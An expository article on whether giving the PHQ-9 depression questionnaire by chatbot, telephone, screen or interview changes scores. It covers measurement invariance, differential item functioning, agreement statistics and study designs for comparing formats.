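# Does the interview format change the answers? The PHQ-9 given by chatbot, and questionnaires given to AI models

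## The PHQ-9 and the ways a chatbot can ask it

The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is a form on which people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks. Doctors use it to screen patients for depression and track its severity, and researchers use it to measure depression in studies. Its designers intended it for people to fill in on their own. Chatbots now ask the same nine questions in conversation, and some software estimates a PHQ-9 score from conversations in which nobody asked the questions.

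Item 4, about feeling tired or having little energy, illustrates the difference. On the form, a person reads the item and ticks one of four options: "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". These are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, so the person's choice directly gives the score for that item.

Suppose a chatbot sends item 4 as a message, and the person types back "maybe sometimes", which isn't one of the options. "Maybe" leaves it unclear whether the person has the symptom, and "sometimes" could mean three days out of fourteen or nine. The chatbot could follow a rule that "sometimes" means "several days" and record a 1. It could also ask, "Would that be several days, or more than half?" If the person answers "most of last week, but this week I've been fine", that is perhaps five of the fourteen days, so the score is again 1. Or the software could take into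 account an earlier remark about sleeping through every afternoon and record a 2. Each of these methods is defensible, but they don't all give the same score. If the person's other eight answers add up to 8, a 1 here gives a total of 9 and a 2 gives a total of 10, the usual cut-off for a positive screen.

### What the questionnaire contains

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, presented the form as a measure of how severe a person's depression is. It is the depression part of a longer questionnaire, itself a self-administered version of PRIME-MD, a diagnostic instrument for common mental disorders. The nine items follow the nine criteria for major depression in the DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time:

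1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
4. tiredness or little energy
5. poor appetite, or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
7. trouble concentrating, for example on reading or television
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or the opposite, being unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead, or of hurting oneself

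A single opening question asks how often the person has been "bothered by" each of the nine problems over the last two weeks. This wording leaves it unclear whether a symptom counts if the person has it but does not mind it. Items 3, 5 and 8 each combine two opposite complaints, and one tick covers either. For example, a person who sleeps four hours a night and a person who sleeps fourteen can both score 3 on the sleep item. In conversation, people will usually mention which of the two complaints they have, although the score does not need that detail.

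The nine values add up to a total between 0 and 27. Totals of 0 to 4 count as minimal depression, 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. Kroenke and colleagues said they started the bands at 5, 10, 15 and 20 because clinicians can remember those numbers easily and because other dividing lines did not noticeably change how the scores related to patients' health and functioning. A tenth question, on how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people, does not count toward the total.

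A second way to read the form is to count symptoms instead of adding points. Five or more symptoms suggest major depression if each is present at least "more than half the days" and item 1 or item 2 is among them. Item 9 is an exception and counts if the thoughts of self-harm are present at all. In the total score, however, item 9 weighs no more than poor appetite, so a person can report thoughts of self-harm on several days and still have a very low score.

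The difference between neighbouring options greatly affects this count. PRIME-MD had asked for a yes or no, but the PHQ-9 offers four options, so its designers had to choose how frequent a symptom must be before it counts. When they required "nearly every day", the form identified 37% of the patients whom an interviewer had diagnosed with major depression. When they required only "more than half the days", it identified 73%, and 94% of the patients without major depression still came out negative. A chatbot that turns loosely worded replies into options makes the same kind of choice for each person.

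The PHQ-9 screens for depression but does not diagnose it. Before making a diagnosis, a clinician still has to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania. In the 2001 study, a mental health professional interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone without seeing their forms and found major depression in 41. Thirty-six of those 41 had scored 10 or more, which gives the cut-off its often repeated sensitivity of 88%. Another 67 patients had scored 10 or more without having major depression, though about half of them had a milder depressive disorder. About a third of the 103 patients who screened positive therefore had major depression.

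Two related questionnaires come up often in research on chatbots. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without item 9, with totals from 0 to 24. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven items and the same four answer options as the PHQ-9, with totals from 0 to 21.

### Reliability and validity

Judging any version of the PHQ-9 requires two concepts from psychological testing, reliability and validity. A reliable questionnaire gives similar results when nothing about the person has changed, and its items tend to agree with one another. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects what it is meant to measure, in this case depression. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid, since it can consistently measure the wrong thing.

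Kroenke and colleagues checked reliability in two ways. They first calculated Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people's answers to the different items go up and down together. It was 0.89 among 3,000 primary care patients and 0.86 among 3,000 patients of obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Telephone interviewers also asked patients the same nine questions, with the same four options, within 48 hours of the written form. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, and the averages were almost identical, at 5.08 on the form and 5.03 by telephone. Because both the day and the format changed, any difference between a patient's two scores could reflect a shift in mood or an effect of talking to a person.

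To test validity, they compared the form with the interviewers' diagnoses and with patients' daily lives. In primary care, patients with totals of 20 or more reported about 28 days in the previous three months when symptoms had kept them from their usual activities, compared with 2.4 days for patients with totals of 1 to 4. This is good evidence that the total measures something real. The comparison with diagnoses is a little weaker than the 88% suggests. The interviewers used PRIME-MD's own diagnostic questions, so the form and the interview covered the same symptoms in similar terms. There were also only 41 cases, so a different result for one of those patients would change the sensitivity by more than two percentage points.

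All of this evidence belongs to a form that people read and ticked, with a human interviewer on the telephone as the only alternative.

### Four kinds of PHQ-9 chatbot

*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a report on a US survey, calls giving the PHQ-9 by chatbot "a reasonable adaptation" because the form is designed for people to fill in themselves. The strength of that argument depends on what the chatbot does, since "PHQ-9 chatbot" can refer to at least four different formats.

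A person answering an item on paper has to understand it, think back over two weeks, estimate how often the problem occurred, decide how much to admit, and match the estimate to one of four options. The formats differ in how many of those steps they leave to the person.

| Format | What the person is asked | What turns the reply into 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | The form's items, one message at a time | The person's own choice of option |
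| Sorted replies | The form's items, answered in free text | Software that matches the words to an option |
| Clarifying model | The form's items, with explanations and follow-up questions | An exchange between the person and a language model |
| Inferred scores | Whatever comes up in conversation | A language model that reads the conversation afterwards |

Chatbots that offer fixed answers stay closest to the paper PHQ-9. Tess, a mental health chatbot that people use through text messages or Facebook Messenger, sends each item with its four options and accepts a number from 0 to 3 as the answer. *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9* (Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge, 2021) tested this version with 3,902 adults in the United States and Canada. All but seven completed it correctly, and those seven typed a number outside the range. The person still does every step of the answering,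 but the questions arrive one at a time in a chat, so the person cannot look over the whole list before starting.

Even here the wording differed slightly from the form's. Tess's instructions explained 0 as "not at all affected" and 3 as "affected nearly every day", where the form uses "bothered". If a person did not confirm that the instructions made sense, Tess rephrased them until the person did.

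Cronbach's alpha for Tess was 0.896, practically the same as for the paper form, so the nine answers were consistent with one another. But Dosovitsky and colleagues did not give the same people a paper form to compare. Their average total was 17.6, far above the average of about 5 among the patients whom Kroenke's team interviewed again. The advertisements that recruited the Tess users had mentioned depression and loneliness, so high scores would be likely in any format. The gap is therefore not evidence of a mode effect, a difference caused by the format itself. Only a direct comparison can show whether a 2 typed to Tess stands for the same severity as a 2 ticked on paper, which is a question of measurement invariance.

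**Sorted replies.** The chatbot asks the form's questions but lets people answer in their own words. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared how several earlier systems handled replies. IGOR, a prototype inside an app for people with multiple sclerosis, offered buttons instead, which makes it a fixed-answer chatbot. Perla, which works in Spanish, matched replies against about 200 phrases per item and their synonyms. Marcus, which was tried with American college students, used a trained text classifier to score free-text replies.

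The person still interprets the question and remembers, but software picks the option. The person may never learn which option it recorded. Marcus, for instance, showed only the total. A list of phrases or a classifier will either assign an option to "maybe sometimes" or fail to match it, and in both cases the person's own judgement about the number of days is missing.

Human interviewers have rules for this situation. American nursing homes give the PHQ-9 to residents as a spoken interview, and AAPC, an association for medical coders, passes on the official instructions. If a resident wavers between two options, the interviewer records the more frequent one. The interviewer records nonsensical replies as no response and must not define terms for the resident. If a resident finds it hard to name a frequency at all, other AAPC guidance allows the interviewer to repeat back what the resident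 seems to have said and ask whether it is right, or to use "unfolding", which breaks one hard choice into several smaller ones. Under the rule about wavering, a person torn between "several days" and "more than half the days" gets a 2. A chatbot whose developer has decided that "sometimes" means "several days" would give the same person a 1. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but scores from the two are not interchangeable.

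**Clarifying model.** The newer chatbots rely on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its input, called the prompt, normally contains the developer's instructions, which the user does not see, followed by the conversation so far. In a PHQ-9 chatbot of this kind, the developer writes the scoring rules as sentences in the prompt, instructing the model to ask the items in order, sort each reply into one of four options, and ask again if the reply is unclear. HopeBot, which Guo and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, works this way. It offered the standard options again after replies such as "maybe sometimes?"

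Asking again is better than silently sorting the answer because the person chooses the option. But it also lets the model affect earlier steps. When the model explains an item or gives an example, it changes how the person understands the question, so two people may end up answering somewhat different questions. Nursing-home interviewers are told not to define terms, while chatbots that clarify items advertise this as a feature.

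**Inferred scores.** In the last format, a scoring model estimates a person's PHQ-9 score from a conversation, so nobody has to ask the nine questions. A scoring model is a language model that converts free speech or text into questionnaire scores. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did this for users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The model read a user's first week of ordinary chat, typically about 80 messages, and returned a single number for the PHQ-9 total.

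Here the person does not answer the questions. The result is no longer a self-report and resembles an observer's rating, because the person has not judged how often they had each symptom. It is also only a total, without item scores, so it can't be used to count symptoms and doesn't include an answer to item 9. The time periods differ too. The Ash users filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation, so their answers covered the two weeks before the chats, while the model read conversations from the week after.

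Many small decisions go into such a rating. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, varied the model and whether the prompt was worded as a questionnaire, in a psychiatrist's voice or as if the patient were answering. Lin also varied whether the model read the whole interview or only the patient's part, whether it answered in digits or letters, and how its output was turned into a score. Combining eleven models with a few options for each of the other choices gave 880 raters, and Lin ran all of them on the same 189 interviews with people who had also filled in the PHQ-8.

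The raters had high internal consistency, with a median alpha of 0.91, slightly above the paper form's. But across the 880 raters, alpha was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how well a rater ranked people who had screened positive on their own PHQ-8 above those who had not. Lin's explanation is that a model can form one overall impression of a person, right or wrong, and apply it evenly to all the symptoms. A rater can also rank people well and still get their scores wrong. Lin compares this to a bathroom scale with its zero in the wrong place, which may put people in the right order by weight but report everyone as too heavy. With a fixed cut-off of 10, such an error changes who screens positive.

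## How to test whether two formats measure the same thing

When a chatbot's users score higher than people who filled in a form, as Tess's users did, the totals alone can't separate a mode effect from a real difference in depression, because nobody can observe severity directly. Researchers can model how severity affects people's answers and test whether the relationship is the same in both formats. They can also design a study so that the two groups don't differ in severity, and the modelling depends heavily on the study's design.

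### How severity becomes an answer

The standard model for questionnaires with ordered options, which Tse, Lai and Zhang explain in *Does strict invariance matter?* (2023), starts with a person's unobserved reaction to one item:

y* = λη + ε

- y* is the strength of the reaction, which can take any value.
- η (eta) is the person's underlying severity. Zero is the average of some reference group, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
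- λ (lambda) is the item's loading, the amount by which y* rises when severity rises by one unit.
- ε (epsilon) is the residual, which covers everything else that affects this answer, such as a new baby that ruins the person's sleep, a misread word or a bad guess about the number of days. It varies around zero in a bell curve.

Each PHQ-9 item has four answer options, so three thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, divide the range of y*. A person answers "not at all" when y* is below τ₁, "several days" when it is between τ₁ and τ₂, "more than half the days" when it is between τ₂ and τ₃, and "nearly every day" when it is above τ₃.

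If σ is the standard deviation of the residual, the chance of answering k or higher is Φ((λη − τₖ)/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The expected item score is the sum of these chances for k = 1, 2 and 3, because each threshold that y* passes adds one point.

Take an item with λ = 0.8, a residual standard deviation of 0.6 and thresholds at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. For a person at η = 0.5, the reaction averages 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That is a third of a residual standard deviation above the lowest threshold, one standard deviation below the middle threshold and two below the highest. Now suppose a chatbot lowers every threshold by 0.2.

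| | Original thresholds | Thresholds lowered by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "several days" or more | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Chance of "more than half the days" or more | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Chance of "nearly every day" | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Expected item score | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| Expected total over nine such items | 7.3 | 9.4 |

The person is equally depressed in both columns, but the expected total rises by about two points, to just below the usual cut-off of 10.

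Ordinary design decisions can move thresholds in this way. When a resident wavers, the nursing-home interviewers record the more frequent option, which lowers all three thresholds. A chatbot that always records "sometimes" as "several days" mainly affects the threshold between that option and "more than half the days", raising it for anyone who uses "sometimes" to mean nine days out of fourteen. Moving a single threshold changes the total less than moving all three. If only the middle threshold in the example drops by 0.2, the expected total rises by about 0.8 points. But the chance that the symptom counts towards major depression, which requires "more than half the days" on most items, still rises from 16% to 25%.

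### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test for measurement invariance by fitting the model to the answers from both formats at once. They start with few restrictions, then force more of the model's parameters to be equal in the two formats at each step and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

| Level | What is equal in both formats | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
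| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How severity relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the thresholds | Average underlying severity |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Raw totals |

Configural invariance means that the items group together in the same way. For the PHQ-9, researchers usually expect one factor, depression, to underlie all nine items. This model rarely fits perfectly. Ryan, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire and Generalized Anxiety Disorder Questionnaire*, found that among patients in London, sleep and tiredness were more closely correlated than depression alone could explain, and so were concentration and restlessness. They allowed the residuals of those pairs to correlate, as most studies of this kind do.

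If the loadings differ, answers to an item depend more strongly on depression in one format than in the other. A chatbot might explain "tired" in a way that leads people to count ordinary tiredness after work, which would make the item a weaker measure of depression. In the example, lowering the loading from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the expected item score from 0.81 to 0.70 for someone at η = 0.5, but from 2.33 to 1.84 for someone at η = 2. The gap between formats depends on how depressed people are, so no single correction would remove it.

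If the loadings and thresholds are equal in the two formats and the items have at least three options, researchers can compare the average of η between the formats. Many researchers don't go on to test whether the residuals are also equal. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023) left out that test as too stringent in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, and Ryan and colleagues called that level of invariance unreasonable and the least important.

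Tse and colleagues disagree when scores are raw totals, which are what doctors and chatbots use for the PHQ-9. If people could answer with any number, residuals would average out to zero in a group's mean score, but with four options they don't. Larger residuals raise the expected totals of mild cases and lower those of severe ones. Suppose a chatbot misreads some replies, so that the residual standard deviation in the example grows from 0.6 to 0.9 while the thresholds stay the same. The expected total for the person at η = 0.5 rises from 7.3 to 8.4, because a low score has more room to go up than down. For a person at η = 2, it falls from 21.0 to 19.7.

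In simulations, Tse and colleagues gave two groups the same average severity but made the residual standard deviation 1.5 times as large in one group for three of ten items. Comparing average scores should produce a false positive 5% of the time, but with five answer options the rate was as high as 18.6%. The error grows when answers cluster at one end of the scale, as they do on the PHQ-9 in the general population, where most people report few symptoms.

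Some evidence suggests that residuals differ between formats. *Charting the course of depression care*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that the PHQ-9's average Cronbach's alpha was 0.87 when people filled it in themselves and 0.81 in interviews. Noisier answers in interviews would produce a lower alpha, but so would interview samples in which people differed less in severity, since alpha falls when people in a group are more alike.

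### Deciding whether the model still fits

Researchers judge these tests mainly by two statistics. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, and its best value is 0. Researchers commonly accept a model with a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.08. When they add a restriction, they usually accept it unless CFI falls by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015.

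Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017), in *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, applied these rules to 23,182 people from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. Among men, CFI was 0.990 at the configural level, 0.987 with equal loadings, still 0.987 with equal thresholds and 0.985 with equal residuals. RMSEA never rose by more than 0.002. They concluded that the PHQ-9 was invariant at all four levels. A conventional significance test rejected equality at every step, but with so many people it will do so even when the differences are too small to matter.

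The cut-offs are conventions, and a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds. Galenkamp and colleagues noted that only a few simulation studies supported them, and none of those studies had examined more than two groups. A change of 0.01 in CFI also doesn't correspond to any particular number of PHQ-9 points. Because few people chose the higher options, the team merged "more than half the days" with "nearly every day" on four items, and everything above "not at all" on item 9. As a result, the test could not detect whether groups differed in their thresholds for choosing between the merged options.

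When a level fails, researchers look for the items responsible. In data from 5,347 Korean adults, Lee and colleagues found that men and women with the same severity of depression scored differently on the sleep item. Once they allowed that item a separate baseline for each sex, the other items passed. This result, called partial invariance, lets researchers estimate average severity while accounting for the difference on the sleep item. It doesn't correct the raw total, which still includes each person's original answer to that item.

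### Adding the format to the model

A second method tests the format's effect on each item directly. The MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes", adds one term:

y* = λη + βm + ε

Here m is 0 for the form and 1 for the chatbot, and β is the direct effect of the format on that item. The model also lets the average of η differ between the two groups by an amount δ. If β is zero for an item, the format affects the answer only through a real difference in severity. If β for tiredness is 0.2, people who talk to the chatbot report more tiredness than equally depressed people who fill in the form. This is called differential item functioning (DIF), and it is equivalent to lowering the item's three thresholds by 0.2. Researchers have used this type of model to compare formats in PHQ-9 answers from more than 34,000 people.

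The basic version can miss some effects. It has one β per item, so all three thresholds move together, and a rule about the word "sometimes" that shifts only one of them will look weaker than it is. It also treats the effect as the same at every level of severity (uniform DIF). Adding a term for the product of η and m lets the effect vary with severity (non-uniform DIF), but *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires* describes the accuracy of MIMIC models in that case as questionable.

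A more serious problem arises when the format affects every item. In the worked example, lowering all thresholds by 0.2 has the same effect on the answers as raising the person's severity by 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A study that finds higher answers on all nine items could therefore report either β = 0.2 for every item and no difference in severity, or β = 0 for every item and chatbot users who are a quarter of a standard deviation more depressed. Both fit the data equally well. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this formally for items with two options. Adding any number c to δ and subtracting λc from each item's β leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so more data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

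Researchers usually solve this by choosing an anchor, an item they assume is free of DIF. This sets β to zero for that item and determines the other values, which are correct only if the assumption is. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items. Group membership has no direct effect on the first three, an effect of 0.6 on the fourth and 0.8 on the fifth. If the researcher chooses the fifth item as the anchor, they can't detect the mistake from the answers. That item will appear free of DIF, the three unaffected items will appear to have effects of −0.8, and the group's average severity will appear 0.8 higher than it is.

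Chen and colleagues proposed a method that needs no anchors and chooses the solution with the smallest direct effects overall. With equal loadings, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. That is a reasonable assumption in educational testing, where a few questions may be unfair to one group, but a poor one for a chatbot. If people are more candid with software, or if a rule for sorting replies favours the higher option, all nine items will probably shift in the same direction. The method would then attribute the shift to real differences in depression.

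An invariance test can show that some items behave differently from the rest, but it can't detect a format effect that raises all items in proportion to their loadings. Randomly assigning people to formats solves this problem because the two groups then have the same severity, apart from sampling error, so δ is zero and any overall shift must come from the format.

Item effects also have to be large enough to matter. Wallin and Huang point out that small effects in the same direction add up in the total, while effects in opposite directions can cancel. In the worked example, if a chatbot lowers the thresholds by 0.2 on four items and raises them by 0.2 on four others, the expected total moves only from 7.3 to 7.4, even though eight of the nine items have changed. That may be acceptable for most purposes, but not if one of the eight is item 9, on self-harm, which clinicians read separately.

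Researchers often set a minimum size for DIF as well as a significance level, so that they don't flag trivial differences. *Score equivalence of paper-, tablet-, and interactive voice response system-based versions* compared symptom questionnaires among cancer patients. It counted an item as having DIF only if including the format improved the prediction of the item's answers by at least 0.02, on a scale similar to the share of variance explained, and no item met that threshold.

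### Whether two scores for the same person agree

Invariance is about how groups of people respond. A clinic that replaces its forms with a chatbot also needs to know whether each patient would get about the same score from both, which requires the same people to answer in both formats. The totals below are invented. Chatbot A scores everyone two points higher than the form does. Chatbot B's average matches the form's, but its scores for individual people vary erratically from their form scores.

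| Person | Form | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Number scoring 10 or more | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The ordinary correlation between scores on the form and scores from chatbot A is 1, although chatbot A flags twice as many people as the form. Correlation only measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, so adding two points to every chatbot score, or doubling every one, leaves it unchanged.

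The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in two versions, and studies don't always make clear which one they report. The consistency version divides the variance between people by that variance plus random error. A constant shift doesn't affect it, so it is also 1 for chatbot A. The absolute-agreement version adds the variance between the two formats' averages to the denominator. Here, the variance between people is 12.8, the variance between the averages of 9 and 11 is 2, and there is no random error, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 12.8/14.8, or 0.86.

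Many researchers would call 0.86 good agreement. The figure also depends on how widely participants' scores vary. Ryan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.86 in patients' face-to-face PHQ-9 totals. With that much spread, the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.96 despite the same two-point shift. A sample that mixes healthy volunteers with severely depressed patients will therefore produce a high ICC for almost any chatbot.

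Bland-Altman limits avoid this because they are expressed in PHQ-9 points. The researcher averages the differences between each person's two scores, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations of those differences. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if they follow a bell curve. For chatbot A every difference is 2, so both limits are 2. For chatbot B the average difference is 0, so comparing averages would show no difference between the formats, but the limits run from −6.2 to 6.2. Someone who scores 8 on the form could plausibly score anywhere from 2 to 14 with chatbot B.

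Agreement on category means that both formats put a person on the same side of the cut-off. Each chatbot agrees with the form on four of the six people. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0.40 for chatbot A and 0.25 for chatbot B. Chatbot A's only errors are flagging two people the form doesn't, and raising its cut-off to 12 would remove them. Chatbot B flags two people, as the form does, but only one of them is the same person, and no new cut-off would make it agree with the form on everyone.

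Each chatbot roughly matches one failure in the model. Lower thresholds produce scores like chatbot A's, and larger residuals produce scores like chatbot B's.

### Randomised groups and crossovers

The simplest sound design assigns each person at random to one format. It can detect a shift in the average score or differential item functioning (DIF) in single items. Because each person answers only once, memory of earlier answers can't affect the results, but the design also can't show whether an individual would get the same score in both formats.

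In a counterbalanced crossover, everyone answers in both formats, in a randomly assigned order. *Randomised controlled comparison of the Health Survey Short Form (SF-12)* (Lungenhausen, Lange and colleagues, 2007) used this design with German headache patients, 823 of whom completed both a mailed questionnaire and a telephone interview at least two weeks apart. The SF-12 is a short general health questionnaire with separate mental and physical scores, and higher scores mean better health.

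The researchers decided in advance to treat the formats as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lay entirely within 2.5 points of zero, a quarter of a standard deviation. This is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen simply because a study is small. Physical scores were 1.8 points better by telephone, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.3, which met the criterion even though the difference was clearly not zero. Mental scores were 3.5 points better by telephone, with an interval from 2.9 to 4.0, which did not. The team attributed the difference in mental scores to people playing down mental problems when they talk to another person.

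The gap between paper and telephone also shrank the second time people answered. In the first round, average mental health was 44.5 on paper and 49.8 by telephone, a gap of 5.3 points. In the second, the gap was 1.7 points. The reported 3.5 is the average of the two. People who had already spoken to an interviewer gave more positive answers on paper two weeks later than people who started on paper, perhaps because they remembered what they had said. For a clinic whose patients will only see one format, the first-round gap is probably more relevant.

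The interval between the two rounds is a compromise. If people answer again after two days, they may remember their answers. If they answer after two weeks, the PHQ-9's "last two weeks" covers an entirely different period, and their symptoms may have changed. Lungenhausen and colleagues could not rule out real improvement between their two rounds.

A control group that fills in the form twice shows how much scores change through repetition alone. Suppose average totals fall from 11 to 10 when people repeat the form, and from 11 to 10.5 when a chatbot asks the questions the second time. Without the control group, the chatbot would appear to lower scores by half a point, when in fact it gives scores half a point higher than a second form would have.

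Counterbalancing can cancel a steady drift of this kind in the averages, but measuring how much individuals' scores vary still requires a group that fills in the form twice. Suppose the limits of agreement between form and chatbot are 6 points either way. If the limits between two completions of the form are 5 points, the chatbot is almost as good as a second form, but if they are 2 points, it is much worse. Kroenke's team reported a correlation between form and telephone scores, which is hard to judge without the same figure for people who filled in the form twice. The German study had no such group either.

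A randomised study can still end up with unequal groups if different people drop out of each format. In the German study, 13.7% of the mailed SF-12 questionnaires were excluded from the analysis because of missing answers, compared with 0.9% of the telephone interviews. A chatbot that requires a usable answer before continuing may produce a similar imbalance, because some people will close the chat.

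### When people choose their own format

Outside experiments, people usually pick the format or a clinic picks it for them. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection*, separate mode effects from mode selection, in which different kinds of people end up in different formats. Younger and more educated people, for example, more often choose to answer online. If people who feel worse prefer the chatbot, chatbot totals will be higher even when the format doesn't change anyone's answers. A group of chatbot users whose severity is 0.25 higher will look the same as a group whose thresholds are 0.2 lower.

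This limits what the existing invariance studies can show about formats. In Amsterdam, participants chose between an online and a paper questionnaire, and an interviewer helped those who could not fill it in alone. Galenkamp and colleagues found the PHQ-9 invariant across all three formats, which is good evidence that the format didn't shift any item more than the others, but not evidence against a shift in all of them. Ryan and colleagues compared 5,084 patients who answered by telephone with 18,501 who answered face to face, and the average totals were almost the same, at 14.25 and 14.13. But the patients were not randomly assigned, and the analysis assumed that each item's baseline was equal in the two formats without testing it. If the telephone patients were somewhat less depressed and the telephone raised their answers, the two differences could have cancelled out.

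Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics helps only if those characteristics explain why people chose their format. If severity itself affects the choice, no list of background variables is enough. Adjusting for the format can also create a false result in a study of something else. Tomova and colleagues give the example of research on whether depression leads people to drink more. Both depression and drinking may make people avoid a face-to-face interview and choose a private questionnaire. Among those who chose the questionnaire, a person who isn't depressed is then more likely to be a heavy drinker, since something made them avoid the interview. Comparing people only within each format therefore distorts the link between depression and drinking, a problem known as collider bias.

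Tomova and colleagues suggest using outside information instead. If a subgroup answers in both formats, or a separate experiment assigns formats at random, researchers can estimate the mode effect there and use it to correct the scores of people who chose their own format. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the two populations match, and few such studies exist.

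## PHQ-9 scores on paper, on screen, by telephone and face to face

Large experiments that randomly assign people to different formats of the PHQ-9 are difficult to fund. Most of the evidence comes from studies that each used one format for their own reasons, and from surveys that offered several. These sources seem to conflict. In pooled data, mostly from medical settings, the PHQ-9 appears to work the same way on paper, on a screen and in an interview, but in several population surveys, people reported better mental health to an interviewer than on a web form.

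### Pooled answers from 88 studies

Harel, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale and Hospital Anxiety*, collected item-by-item PHQ-9 answers from 34,529 people in 88 studies. The original researchers had all checked a depression questionnaire against diagnostic interviews, and none had recruited people because of known depression. The average total score was 5.3, and 11% of the participants had major depression.

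Harel's team compared self-completed questionnaires with interviews. They also compared questionnaires completed in clinics or research sites with those completed in private settings such as the home, paper questionnaires with electronic ones, and in-person interviews with telephone interviews. They used MIMIC models, which estimate how the format affects answers to each item, separately from differences in depression severity, and adjusted for age, sex, care setting and the country's level of development.

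Most items showed statistically significant differential item functioning (DIF), but most of the effects were small. The largest was between paper and electronic forms on item 4, tiredness. Item 9, on self-harm, showed very little DIF, although it is probably the item people find hardest to answer honestly.

To see whether the item effects mattered for the whole questionnaire, the team estimated each person's severity twice from the same answers, once ignoring DIF and once correcting for it. The last two columns show the absolute differences, in standard deviations of severity.

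| Formats compared | People in each group | Correlation between the two estimates | Difference in average severity | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-administered, interview | 21,258 and 12,679 | 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Clinic or research site, private setting | 15,545 and 5,713 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Paper, electronic | 19,747 and 1,511 | 0.997 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| In person, telephone | 7,494 and 5,185 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

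Across all ten comparisons, which included two other depression questionnaires, the correlations and intraclass correlations were between 0.995 and 1.000. Harel and colleagues concluded that total scores did not differ materially between formats and that clinicians can choose a format based on preference, feasibility or cost.

A correlation of 0.999 means only that correcting individual items for the format hardly changes how depressed anyone appears relative to the others. Each correlation compares two calculations from one set of answers, so it doesn't show that a person would get the same score on paper and by telephone. It also can't reveal a shift in all nine items, which would appear as a real difference in depression in both versions of the model.

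Severity differed by 0.60 standard deviations between in-person and telephone interviews. That is roughly three PHQ-9 points if one standard deviation of severity corresponds to about 5.4 points, the standard deviation of the totals. Either the telephone studies recruited people with different levels of depression or the telephone changed the answers, and we can't tell which from the pooled data. I would expect a true telephone effect to run in the same direction on similar questionnaires, but on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale the difference was 0.38 in the opposite direction. Differences between the studies are therefore the likelier explanation. The tiny gap between self-administration and interviews is also weak evidence that they are equivalent, because a difference between the samples could have offset an effect of the format.

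The comparison between paper and electronic forms is the most relevant to chatbots, but the electronic group was the smallest. Only 1,511 people, about 4% of the total, used a computer, tablet or similar device. Correcting for DIF cut the apparent difference in severity by almost half, from 0.27 to 0.14. Some of that difference therefore arose because people with the same level of depression answered particular items differently on a screen than on paper.

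### Telephone answers in London and Argentina

Ryan and colleagues studied 23,672 patients at a London therapy service and found that average PHQ-9 totals by telephone and face to face differed by only 0.12 points. The estimated difference in underlying severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, however, telephone patients averaged 12.98 and face-to-face patients 12.42, a clearly significant difference. Ryan and colleagues suggested that socially anxious people may feel more comfortable on the telephone, or that more anxious people may be more likely to answer by telephone. A person asked the questions in both formats, so the study provides little evidence about the difference between an interview and a form.

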